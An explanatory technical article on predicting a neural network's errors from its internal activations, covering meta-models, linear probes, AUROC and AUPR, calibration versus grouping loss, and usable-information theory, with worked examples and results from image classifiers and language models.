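# Predicting a Neural Network's Errors from Its Internal Activations

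## What a meta-model is and how its predictions are scored

Trained neural networks make mistakes, usually without any outward sign. In error prediction, a second, much smaller model receives some information about a single output of the network and estimates how likely that output is to be wrong. Researchers have applied the method to image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, and to large language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

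Suppose a language model controls a calendar program. A user asks for a meeting on 3 June, and the model issues a command with the date 6 March. The date is valid, so the program accepts the command without an error message. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, looked for this and other kinds of mistakes in 18 language models on 750 tasks each. Their detector is a small classifier that reads numbers from inside the language model at the last token of the command and returns a probability that the command is wrong. A high probability could be a reason to hold the command back.

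The base network is the trained network whose errors one wants to predict. Each of its layers turns the input into a vector of numbers, called the layer's activation or hidden state. A language model computes one such vector per layer for each token. At the end, the softmax function converts the network's last raw scores into probabilities over the possible answers or next tokens. The softmax confidence is the probability of the answer that the network chose. The meta-model is a second model, trained to predict the error label, which is 1 if the base network's output was wrong on a given input and 0 if it was right. Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2019) used the name in *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes* for a predictor on top of an image classifier.

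### The training recipe

1. Freeze the base network, so that its weights, and therefore its answers, no longer change.
2. Run it on examples with known answers that it did not meet in training.
3. Compare each output with the known answer and write down the error label.
4. Extract features for each example: activations, output probabilities, or anything else the meta-model is to read.
5. Fit a binary classifier that predicts the error label from the features, and test it on further examples that neither model has met.

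In the tool-call study the features are the activation *h* of one layer at the command's last token, and the classifier is logistic regression:

p(wrong) = σ(w · h + b)

Here *w* holds one learned weight for each number in *h*, *b* is a learned constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If *y* is the error label and *p* the predicted probability, the loss on an example is −log p when y = 1 and −log(1 − p) when y = 0. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to minimize the average loss plus a penalty on large weights. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies the same steps to math problems that a language model works through in writing. The label is 1 when the final answer is wrong, and the training set contains only 100 problems.

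The examples in step 2 have to be new to the base network because a network that has fitted its training data closely gets nearly all of it right. The error labels would then be almost all zeros, and the meta-model would have few mistakes to learn from. Activations on memorised examples may also differ from activations on fresh ones, which are what the meta-model will meet in use. (For a language model trained on much of the public web, outsiders can rarely be certain that an example is new.)

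Training an error predictor on held-out data does not always work better. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) trained theirs on the image classifier's own training data, although the classifier made few errors there, and found that using a small held-out set gave worse results. An accurate classifier also makes few errors on a small held-out set, so holding data out may not provide more errors to learn from. They also replaced the right-or-wrong label with the probability that the classifier gives to the true class, which still varies from case to case when almost every answer is right. With K classes, the answer must be right if this probability is above 1/2 and wrong if it is below 1/K.

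The number of errors also limits how precisely anyone can measure a meta-model's performance. Yeats and colleagues kept 30% of their 750 examples, or 225 commands, for testing. If a tenth of those are wrong, the test set for that model contains only about 22 errors, and a gap of a few hundredths between two layers' scores could easily be noise.

Errors are easy to label for image classifiers, where the true class is already recorded, but harder to label for free text. When the output is a command, a program can parse it and compare it with the expected call. For answers to factual questions, *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) uses a larger language model to judge each answer against a reference under three wordings of the instruction, and keeps only the answers on which all three verdicts agree. A human check agreed with 98 of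 100 labels. The labels are clean, but the filter also removes disputed answers, which may well be the ones where error prediction is hardest. Studies often exclude refusals and unreadable outputs too. For example, *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025) leaves out every case without a valid final answer. A label of 0 means only that the answer was correct, and a language model can reach a correct answer through a faulty intermediate step.

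### Probes

The classifier in the tool-call study is a probe, a small, usually linear classifier that takes the activations of a frozen network as its input. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes to study a network's layers, not to predict its errors. They trained a separate linear classifier at each layer of an image classifier to predict the picture's true class, then compared the results across layers. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probes' error rate fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block of layers, rarely rising from one layer to the next. They compared probes to thermometers because a probe takes a measurement without changing the network. They also pointed out that probes can be trained to predict other labels. A probe trained on the error label instead of the true class predicts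 the network's errors.

A probe with too many input numbers can fit labels that have no relation to the activations, so its accuracy on the training examples is no evidence that it has found such a relation. Language models have activations large enough for this to happen. One activation of Llama 3.3 70B, the base network in one of the tool-call experiments, has 8,192 entries, while the probe had 525 training examples. A linear classifier with that many weights can usually fit any set of 525 labels, even random ones. The penalty on large weights limits this overfitting, but only testing the probe on new examples shows whether it has found a real relation between the activations and the labels.

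Even a probe that passes this test shows only that the layer contains information about errors and that this information is easy to read out. It does not show that the network uses the information or that the information arises in that layer. Liu and colleagues therefore present their readings as predictive measurements and make no claim about mechanism.

### What the meta-model may read

A white-box predictor uses the base network's activations, attention or gradients. Attention is how heavily a language model draws on each earlier token, and gradients measure how much some quantity, such as the training loss, would change if the network's weights changed slightly. A probability-only predictor receives only the base network's output probabilities. A black-box predictor receives only the network's inputs and outputs, such as a question and the text of the answer.

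The simplest predictor that uses only output probabilities treats low softmax confidence as a sign of error, and it needs no training. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed it as the standard of comparison. White-box predictors still have to beat it to justify their extra access to the network's internals.

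Papers use "black-box" and "grey-box" in conflicting ways, so anyone comparing their results has to check what information each predictor received. Chen and colleagues apply "blackbox" to a meta-model that reads the full vector of output probabilities. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, calls that access grey-box and reserves black-box for methods that use only generated text. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) uses only two levels of access and counts token probabilities as white-box.

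*MetaErr* (Totakura and Chakraborty, 2026) is stricter than any of these. Its meta-model learns from a record of which images the base network got right. After that, it needs only the new image to make a prediction, so the base network does not have to run. (The paper calls its held-out images a "probe set", which is unrelated to probes in the sense above.) The black-box method in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* (2024) takes its features from the hidden states of a different model, an open language model that reads the question and the answer.

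The terms also differ in work on auditing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines white-box access as full access to a system, including its weights and the ability to train it further. Under this definition, access to activations alone can count as grey-box, but many of the predictors that other papers call white-box need only activations.

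### AUROC

A meta-model produces a score for each output. Accuracy is a poor measure of how good these scores are. If a tenth of the outputs are wrong, a predictor that labels every output as right is 90% accurate but finds none of the errors.

The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose the meta-model gives two errors the scores 0.8 and 0.4, and three correct cases the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The error at 0.8 outranks all three correct cases, and the error at 0.4 outranks the two at 0.3 and 0.1. The error scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one error and one correct case, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

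The same number is also the area under a curve, which explains its full name, area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve comes from lowering a threshold step by step from the highest score to the lowest and flagging every case at or above it. Each step adds a point that plots the share of errors flagged against the share of correct cases flagged. In the example, the curve stays at one half until the threshold passes the correct case at 0.6, then reaches 1 at the next error, and the area under it is again 5/6.

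Some meta-models, such as those of Totakura and Chakraborty and of Liu and colleagues, predict correctness instead of error. This does not change AUROC, because reversing all the scores and swapping the two groups leaves the same pairs correctly ranked. AUROC also depends on the test cases, and is higher when many of the errors are obvious than when they are subtle. Belikova and Rykov warn against comparing scores across benchmarks that define and label errors differently, and the warning applies to most of the AUROC figures in this literature.

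### When errors are rare

AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, which makes it convenient for comparing base networks with different error rates. But it does not show how well the predictor will work for a user, so it helps to also measure recall and precision. Recall is the share of errors that the predictor flags, and precision is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong.

The largest language models in the tool-call study, with 70 billion weights each, got roughly 9% to 15% of their commands wrong. When set to catch 90% of those errors, probes on the models' later layers also flagged about 34% of the correct commands, on average. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 commands are wrong, a probe catches 90 errors and raises 306 false alarms, so its precision is 90 out of 396, or 23%. If only 10 of the 1,000 are wrong, the same probe catches 9 errors and raises about 337 false alarms,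 so its precision falls below 3%, although its AUROC is unchanged.

For this reason many papers also report AUPR, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall over all thresholds. Random scores give an AUPR about equal to the share of errors, so the same value can be impressive in one dataset and poor in another. Hendrycks and Gimpel's results for softmax confidence on three sets of images show how far the two measures can diverge:

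| Images | Share of wrong answers | AUROC | AUPR for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.7% | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 5.0% | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.62 |

Error prediction works best on MNIST when measured by AUROC, but best on CIFAR-100 when measured by AUPR, which is 0.62 there and 0.48 on MNIST. An AUPR is close to meaningless without a stated target and error rate, because it depends on both. Random scores give an AUPR about equal to the share of errors. MNIST's 0.48 is about 28 times that share, while CIFAR-100's 0.62 is only three times, so MNIST is ahead again relative to chance. If the target is instead the correct answers on MNIST, the same scores give an AUPR of 1.00, compared with 0.98 for random scores.

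The imbalance gets worse as the unit of prediction gets smaller. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) scores single tokens and treats AUPR as the more informative measure because only a few tokens in a response are wrong.

### Ranking and calibration

AUROC and AUPR measure how well scores rank errors above correct outputs. They don't measure calibration, which is how closely scores match observed error rates. If scores are well calibrated, about 80% of outputs with a score near 0.8 are wrong. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for language models, measures calibration with the expected calibration error. This metric sorts predictions into ten bins by score, finds the gap between the average score and the actual error rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions.

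The five scores from the AUROC example average 0.44, which is close to the actual error rate of 0.40 (two of the five outputs are wrong). Dividing every score by ten lowers the average to 0.044, so the scores badly understate the risk of error, but AUROC is still 0.83 because any rescaling that keeps the order leaves it unchanged. A predictor that gives every output a score of 0.40 is perfectly calibrated for this group but cannot tell one output from another.

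It is not always obvious whether a calibration method preserves the ranking of cases by confidence. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a constant before softmax turns them into probabilities. With three or more classes, this can change the ranking, as Chen and colleagues write, although Corbière and colleagues write that it does not. For example, suppose one input has raw scores 4, 2 and −20, and another has 4, 1 and 1. Their softmax confidences are 0.88 and 0.91, but after the scores are divided by 2 they are 0.73 and 0.69, so their order reverses. Such swaps seem to matter little in practice, since temperature scaling left the results in Chen and colleagues' experiments essentially unchanged. Other methods do more damage. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) tested a range of calibration methods and found that they often made softmax confidence worse at separating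 errors from correct answers.

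## How hidden layers can hold error information that the output probabilities lose

Recalibration can bring a network's output probabilities closer to its observed error rates, but it adds no information about which outputs are wrong. To get that information, an error predictor has to use another source, such as the input or the hidden layers. Hidden layers help only if the network's last steps discard information about errors or leave it in a form that a small classifier cannot use.

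### Information shrinks from input to output

Let X be the input to a frozen network, h the activations that one of its layers computes from X, p the output probabilities that the remaining layers compute from h, and E the error label. The mutual information between E and X is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about E, averaged over inputs:

I(E; X) = H(E) − H(E | X)

H(E) is the entropy of E, a measure of how uncertain the label is before anyone sees the input, and H(E | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If 10% of a network's outputs are wrong, H(E) is 0.47 bits. According to the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, no computation on X can produce information about E that X did not already contain. Since h is a function of X, and p is a function of h:

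I(E; X) ≥ I(E; h) ≥ I(E; p)

Hidden states can contain information about errors that the output probabilities lack. But the input contains at least as much information as the hidden states, so with unlimited data and computation, a black-box predictor that sees the full input could predict errors as well as any white-box predictor.

A language model that samples its answers can get the same question right once and wrong the next time, so X has to include the text of the answer as well as the question. h stands for a layer's activations at every token, so a probe that reads the activations at only one token may miss information that reaches the output through the others.

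In language models, the step from X to h seems to lose no information. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a transformer almost always gives different prompts different final states at the last token, and that training by gradient descent preserves this property. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same state. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, and rounding the numbers coarsely can make two states coincide. When different prompts do have different states, h identifies X exactly, so I(E; h) = I(E; X). This is of limited help in predicting errors, because the text of a question also identifies the question, and that alone does not make the model's errors easy to predict.

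### What the output layer discards

The last layer of an image classifier multiplies the final hidden vector by a matrix of output weights and adds a constant vector:

l = Wᵀh + b

The entries of l are the logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. If h has more entries than there are classes, some directions v satisfy Wᵀv = 0, and moving h along such a direction changes no logit. ResNet-50's final layer turns 2,048 numbers into 1,000 logits, so at least 1,048 independent directions have no effect on them.

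The part of the hidden vector h that the output weights ignore can help identify pictures that belong to none of the network's classes. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a score based on how much of h's length lies in this part. With a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the score separated pictures of textures from ordinary ImageNet pictures with an AUROC of 0.955, better than scores based on logits or probabilities. It did worse on pictures of living species, where telling the two sets apart depends on fine differences between classes. Detecting pictures from outside the network's classes also covers only some of its errors, because the network can confuse the classes it was trained on.

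Softmax discards one more thing. It computes

pᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

Adding a constant c to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by exp(c). *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) gives the example of logits 20 and 18, which produce the same probabilities as 30 and 28 (0.88 and 0.12). It argues that the lost offset indicates how much support the model has for its answer, because training restrains the size of the logits and lets them grow only when the model is confident. This cancellation does not show whether the offset helps predict errors. The probabilities do preserve the differences between logits, so doubling 20 and 18 to 40 and 36 raises the larger probability from 0.88 to 0.98.

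The output layer of a language model has the opposite shape. The smallest GPT-2 model maps 768 numbers to 50,257 logits, one per token in its vocabulary, so its output weights need not ignore any direction. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that about a dozen directions nevertheless have almost no effect on the logits. Some neurons in the last layer write almost entirely to those directions, which makes the hidden vector longer. Just before the output layer, a normalization step divides the vector by its standard deviation. A longer vector means a larger divisor, so all the logits move closer together and the model becomes less confident, usually without changing its top choice. These directions therefore do influence the probabilities, but only through a single number, the overall scale. (Normalization also hides the length of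 the vector itself, which some error predictors read directly.)

*HARP* (2025) bases a detector of false statements on the part of a language model's hidden state that the output weights map to nearly zero. If such a detector works, that part contains information about errors, but the rest of the state could contain the same information and carry it into the output probabilities.

Apart from those few directions, a language model's output layer loses little information. In exact arithmetic, the 50,257 probabilities would nearly determine the normalized final state. The input, the hidden state and the full set of probabilities may therefore contain nearly the same information in the sense of the inequality. If so, any advantage of hidden states over the full set of probabilities must come from their information being easier to use. Most probability-only predictors, however, discard far more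 than softmax does, because they keep only the probability of the chosen token or an average over the answer.

### Usable information

Information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. To such an observer, an encrypted message is as informative as the plain text, although nobody else can read it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to motivate a definition that depends on the observer. Let V be the set of classifiers that the observer may use. For the error label, the definition becomes:

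H_V(E | X) = the lowest average of −log f(E | X) that any classifier f in V can reach

I_V(X → E) = H_V(E) − H_V(E | X)

Here f(E | X) is the probability that f gives to the true value of E, and H_V(E) is the lowest loss when the classifier gets no input and so has to give every case the same probability. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers, H_V(E | h) is the average loss of the best linear probe on h.

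With a restricted V, the data processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can increase usable information. For example, decrypting a message doesn't increase its mutual information with the enemy's plans, but it makes the plans much easier to predict. A neural network's layers can similarly make its errors easier to predict. A linear classifier trained on raw pixels can hardly predict which images a network will get wrong, but one trained on a later layer may do well, because the network has already turned the pixels into features such as shapes and objects.

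The amount of data matters too. If N is the number of examples, Xu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the usable information measured on those examples differs from the true value by at most

4R + 2B √(2 log(1/δ) / N)

R is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the classifiers in V can fit random labels, and B is the largest absolute value of a predicted log probability. A richer set of classifiers may extract more information, but it has a larger R and so needs more examples to separate real patterns from chance.

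The bound is too loose to certify a typical error probe. The tool-call probe described earlier had 525 training examples. If its probabilities stay between 1% and 99%, B is 4.6, and for δ = 0.05 the second term alone is 0.98, which is more than the entropy of an evenly split binary label (0.69 in the same units). The bound does explain why simple classifiers suit small datasets.

A small black-box predictor trained from scratch would have to learn from a few hundred error labels what the base network learned from its entire training set, whereas a probe starts with features the base network already computes. A black-box predictor can avoid much of this learning by using features from another pretrained model, as *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* does.

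The same framework gives a way to measure what hidden states add to the output probabilities. It is tempting to score one predictor on each and subtract. But two predictors with equal scores may catch different errors, in which case combining them would help. *Conditional probing* (2021) instead compares a predictor that reads only the baseline B with one that reads both B and the hidden state:

I_V(h → E | B) = H_V(E | B) − H_V(E | B, h)

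Li, Ma and Wang (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, using AUROC instead of log-loss. They tested two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on two cybersecurity tasks. One task was to recall the catalogue identifiers of attack techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that does not exist. The other was to answer multiple-choice questions. The baseline combined the prompt, the answer, token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers, so it was much stronger than softmax confidence.

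| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden state alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

On the identifier task, the hidden state scores well alone but adds almost nothing to the baseline, partly because the baseline leaves little room for improvement. The gains on multiple choice are larger, but they depend on how well the baseline uses the available text. When Li, Ma and Wang let the baseline read Llama's full written response as well as the option it chose, the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039, so about a third of the hidden state's apparent contribution was already available in the text.

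The gain also depends on the classifier. Replacing the logistic regression on Qwen's hidden states with a small neural network reduced the multiple-choice gain from 0.029 to 0.005, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The hidden states still had the same mutual information with the errors, but the more flexible classifier used it less effectively.

### Two groups with the same confidence

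A network can have perfectly calibrated confidence and still have usable error information in its hidden layers. Suppose a binary classifier answers 2,000 questions with a confidence of 0.90 each time. Half the questions come from group A, where 2% of its answers are wrong, and half from group B, where 18% are wrong. It makes 20 + 180 = 200 errors, so its overall accuracy is 90%, which matches its confidence. But because every answer has the same confidence score, the score's AUROC for separating correct answers from errors is 0.5 (a tie counts as half a success).

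Suppose one entry of a hidden layer is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. A probe that reads this entry gives every case in group B a higher error score than every case in group A. Group B contains 90% of the errors (180 of 200) and 46% of the correct answers (820 of 1,800). A randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct answer with probability 0.90 × 0.54 = 0.49. The two tie, because they come from the same group, with probability 0.90 × 0.46 + 0.10 × 0.54 = 0.46. Counting ties as one half gives an AUROC of 0.49 + 0.23 = 0.72.

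Among these cases, p contains no information about the errors, and h contains 0.058 bits of the 0.469 bits of uncertainty. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study this gap under the name grouping loss. They use a known result that splits a classifier's average loss into three parts:

- calibration loss, from confidence that is too high or too low on average among cases with the same score;
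- grouping loss, from giving the same score to cases with different true probabilities;
- irreducible loss, from uncertainty that remains even if one knows the true probability of each case.

In the example, these are 0, 0.058 and 0.411 bits. Recalibration can change the score the two groups share but cannot give them different scores, so the grouping loss remains.

Real networks show the same pattern on some kinds of data. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 image classifiers by sorting pictures into bins of similar confidence, then using a decision tree on the second-to-last layer to split each bin into regions with different accuracy. For most of the networks, they found substantial grouping loss on pictures of ImageNet objects in unusual forms, such as paintings, toys and origami. They found little or none on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Similarly, a language model that sorts questions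 by topic showed grouping loss only on topics absent from its training data. The method gives a lower bound on grouping loss, so some may exist even where none was measured.

For language models that answer questions, *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives questions about US state capitals and requests for citations in functional analysis as examples of groups. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024), Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues asked the language model Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people. Its confidence was close to its accuracy overall and for Americans and French people, but far off for almost all Indian and Chinese people. The result doesn't directly concern output probabilities, because they measured confidence by how well repeated answers agreed, but it shows that good average calibration can hide large errors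 in some groups.

### Why an ideal classifier leaves nothing to find

A better-trained classifier in the two-group example would give group A a confidence of 0.98 and group B a confidence of 0.82. Its confidence would then rank the cases as well as the probe does, and the group feature would add nothing.

Proposition 4.1 in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* is the general version of this point. Let Y be the true label, 0 or 1, and f(X) the probability that the classifier gives to label 1. Cross-entropy is the loss that the tool-call probe minimizes, here applied to Y and f(X). (The paper prints it without the minus signs.) If a share q of cases with input x have label 1, the expected loss on them is

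−q log f − (1 − q) log(1 − f)

The derivative with respect to f is zero at f = q, so the ideal classifier f* outputs exactly the true probability, P(Y = 1 | X = x). It follows that

Y ⊥ X | f*(X)

Once f*(X) is known, the input contains no further information about the label. The classifier answers 1 when f*(X) is above 1/2, so its chance of error is the smaller of f*(X) and 1 − f*(X). The input therefore adds no information about errors either, and neither do the hidden layers, since they are functions of the input. This result requires a classifier that can represent any function and that minimizes the loss over the whole population of cases, not just a training sample.

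Part of this holds for real networks too. When training has minimized the loss with respect to the last layer's weights, (Y − f) × hⱼ averages zero over the training data for every entry hⱼ of the last hidden vector. In the two-group example, suppose the classifier always answers 1. Then Y − f averages +0.08 in group A and −0.08 in group B. If the group feature were an entry of the last hidden vector, its product with Y − f would average −0.04, so the loss would not yet be minimized. Further training would change the weight on that entry and increase the difference between the two groups' confidences.

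A probe could still find the group feature in several cases. The feature may be present in an earlier layer but not in the last one. The classifier may have fitted its training examples so closely that neither group had many errors left to learn from. Or the groups may have had similar error rates in training but different ones in use, which fits the finding by Perez-Lebel and colleagues that grouping loss appears mainly on unfamiliar data.

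*Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* offers a different explanation for language models, based on the loss function. According to its Corollary 4.2, for any loss whose minimum is not at the true probability, there is some distribution of cases for which the input contains information about Y that the output lacks. Even if this is true, it would not show that language models encounter such a distribution.

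The claim is also too broad. The loss (Y − √f)² has its minimum at f = q², which differs from q whenever q is strictly between 0 and 1. But q² determines q, so the output still contains all the information the input provides about Y, whatever the distribution. A loss destroys information only if it leads to the same output for different values of q. The absolute error |Y − f| does this because its minimum is at f = 1 for every q above 1/2, so it would give both groups in the example a confidence of 1.

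The paper then argues that language models fall outside Proposition 4.1 because their training uses other losses, such as the negative log-likelihood of the next token. But that loss is cross-entropy over all the tokens in the vocabulary. An ideal next-token predictor would output the true probability of every token, and its hidden layers would add no information about which token comes next. So the choice of loss does not explain why hidden layers help predict a language model's errors.

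One explanation is that next-token training rewards a model for predicting what a text contains, which is not always what is true. For example, two questions might each have one answer that appears in 70% of texts and another that appears in 30%. The majority answer is right for the first question but repeats a common misconception for the second. An ideal next-token predictor would give the same probabilities in both cases. Its hidden states differ between the two questions, so they could contain signs of a misconception that the probabilities lack. More training data of the same kind would not make the probabilities distinguish the two cases.

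How much this matters seems to depend on the kind of model. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled several answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They tested models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights on four sets of questions. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. On questions like these, texts are evidently accurate enough for a base model's confidence to match its accuracy on average. Models were no longer reliably calibrated after instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) or when they reasoned step by step before answering.

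Their explanation of calibration does not require an ideal model. If a model is 70% confident on some questions but right on only 60% of them, it could reduce its training loss by shifting some probability away from the answers it rates most probable. Training should find such easy improvements, provided that the model can estimate early on how likely it is to give each answer. But calibration is a weaker property than the independence in Proposition 4.1. A base model can be right on 70% of the questions on which it is 70% confident and still be right far more often on some of them than on others. Limited data and capacity are therefore enough to leave error information in a base model's hidden layers, and instruction tuning adds another mismatch between probability and correctness.

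### How much error information there is

A hidden state may still contain little information about errors. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) distinguishes refusing to answer from answering correctly. The model itself produces the refusal, so something in its late hidden states must encode it. Correctness also depends on facts about the world, and the model need not represent whether its answer matches them. In the paper's experiments, hidden states improved the accuracy of correctness predictions by only 2.4 percentage points over the best baseline built from the prompt, which included the question's category. On obscure questions alone, they lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, and both differences are small enough to be noise.

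Some of the information in hidden states reflects how hard the question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass their hidden states through the same layers several times. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions across different questions once the baseline included question difficulty. They could still help distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question, which difficulty cannot do.

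The hidden state can contain the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one. In one task from *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), with about 50 possible answers, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 74% of the cases that the model got wrong, compared with about 2% for guessing. An error predictor could compare the probe's answer with the model's and flag any disagreement. However, the right answer may also have had the second-highest output probability in many of these cases, in which case a predictor using only the output probabilities could have detected the same sign of error.

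## Linear probes at every layer as features

If a hidden layer contains the right answer and the network still outputs a wrong one, a probe on that layer will predict a different class from the network. An error predictor can check every layer for such differences at once. Chen and colleagues built one for image classifiers. Its probes learn to predict the true class, and a second classifier learns which patterns of probe outputs occur when the network is wrong.

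### How the method works

Let f₁, …, fₙ be the layers of the base network, so that x₁ = f₁(x), x₂ = f₂(x₁) and so on up to xₙ, the vector of output probabilities. With the base network frozen, the method has four steps:

1. For each layer i, train a linear probe to predict the picture's true class from that layer's activations: ŷᵢ = softmax(Wᵢxᵢ + bᵢ).
2. Run a picture through the network and sort each probe's outputs by the network's own ranking of the classes. The first number is then always the probe's probability for the class that the network chose, and the second its probability for the network's runner-up.
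3. Join the sorted outputs of all the probes into one vector.
4. Train a binary classifier on these vectors to predict whether the network's answer is right.

Sorting lets a simple classifier compare layers. Suppose the network answers "deer" with probability 0.8, while a probe on an earlier layer gives "deer" 0.2 and "horse" 0.7. Sorting puts the probe's probability for the network's answer, here 0.2, in the same position whichever class the network chose. The classifier can therefore learn a single weight that makes a low value in that position count as a sign of error for every class.

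Chen and colleagues tried three classifiers for step 4. Logistic regression takes a weighted sum of all the probe outputs, as the tool-call probe does with activations:

z = σ(θ · [ŷ₁ ŷ₂ … ŷₙ])

Here θ denotes the weights, and z is the estimated probability that the answer is right, so 1 − z is the error score. Gradient boosting instead sums the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the ones before it. Trees can express conditions that a weighted sum cannot, such as "the last layer is confident but the layer before it predicts another class". Two-layer neural networks did about as well as the trees, so the paper gives no separate results for them.

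Each probe reduces its layer to ten numbers, one per class, so a network with 17 probes gives the meta-model 170 inputs. This mostly removes information unrelated to the class, such as a sign that the picture is blurred, before the meta-model can use it. The probes are not trained on the error label, unlike the tool-call probe, which learns to predict it directly from the activations.

### Clean and corrupted labels

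CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures. Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet on 30,000 of the training pictures, fitted both the probes and the meta-model on another 10,000, and used the last 10,000 for tuning. Holding back data lowered the network's test accuracy to 90.4%, compared with 92.5% for the same design trained on all 50,000.

In a second version of the experiment, they gave a random 30% of the pictures a wrong label, to imitate careless crowd workers. The test labels stayed clean. The base network's accuracy fell to 77.4%. (The paper lists only the meta-model's pictures and the tuning pictures as corrupted, but the drop in accuracy implies that the base network's training labels contained the noise too.)

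They also tested each predictor on a pool that combined the CIFAR-10 test pictures with those of CIFAR-100, whose classes do not overlap with CIFAR-10's. The network has no correct answer available for a CIFAR-100 picture, so all its answers on them count as errors. The AUROC values were:

| Predictor | Clean labels | Noisy labels | Clean, pooled with CIFAR-100 | Noisy, pooled with CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
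| Softmax confidence | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Output probabilities, logistic | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Output probabilities, boosted | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| All probes, logistic | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| All probes, boosted | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

With clean labels, the probes add nothing to softmax confidence, even on the pool with unfamiliar pictures. A well-trained classifier's confidence already reflects most of the information about the class in its layers. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning using a Dirichlet Meta-Model*, Shen, Bu and colleagues (2022) reran the method with clean labels on other networks. It scored lower than softmax confidence on both CIFAR-10 (0.902 against 0.921) and CIFAR-100 (0.803 against 0.868).

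Chen and colleagues could not explain why logistic regression on all the probes scored 0.88, below the 0.91 of the probability-only version. It could have matched that version by giving every layer but the last a weight of zero, so the extra features did harm. One possible cause is that the probes and the meta-model learned from the same 10,000 pictures. A probe does better on pictures it was fitted to, so its differences from the network are a more reliable sign of error on those pictures than on new ones, and the meta-model may learn to give them too much weight. Fitting the probes on one half of the pictures and the meta-model on the other would test this.

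With noisy labels, boosted probes beat softmax confidence by 0.14. Training a meta-model on the ten output probabilities, which needs no access to hidden layers, accounts for 0.06 of that gain, so at most 0.08 could be due to the probes.

Noise in the meta-model's training labels also corrupts the error labels. A right answer is marked as an error 30% of the time, and a wrong answer is marked as right about 3% of the time (0.30 × 1/9). If the network is as accurate on these pictures as on the test set, about half of the answers marked as errors are actually right. The meta-model can still learn a good ranking, because answers that are more likely to be wrong are also more likely to be marked as errors. But its scores are too low, because even an answer that is certain to be right is marked as right only 70% of the time.

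Chen and colleagues also report precision and recall for right answers rather than errors. Recall is the share of right answers that the predictor accepts, and precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. At 70% recall under noisy labels, precision was 0.95 with boosted probes and 0.87 with softmax confidence. At that recall, on a test set with 7,740 right answers and 2,260 errors, both predictors accept 5,418 right answers, but the probes also accept about 285 errors and softmax confidence about 810.

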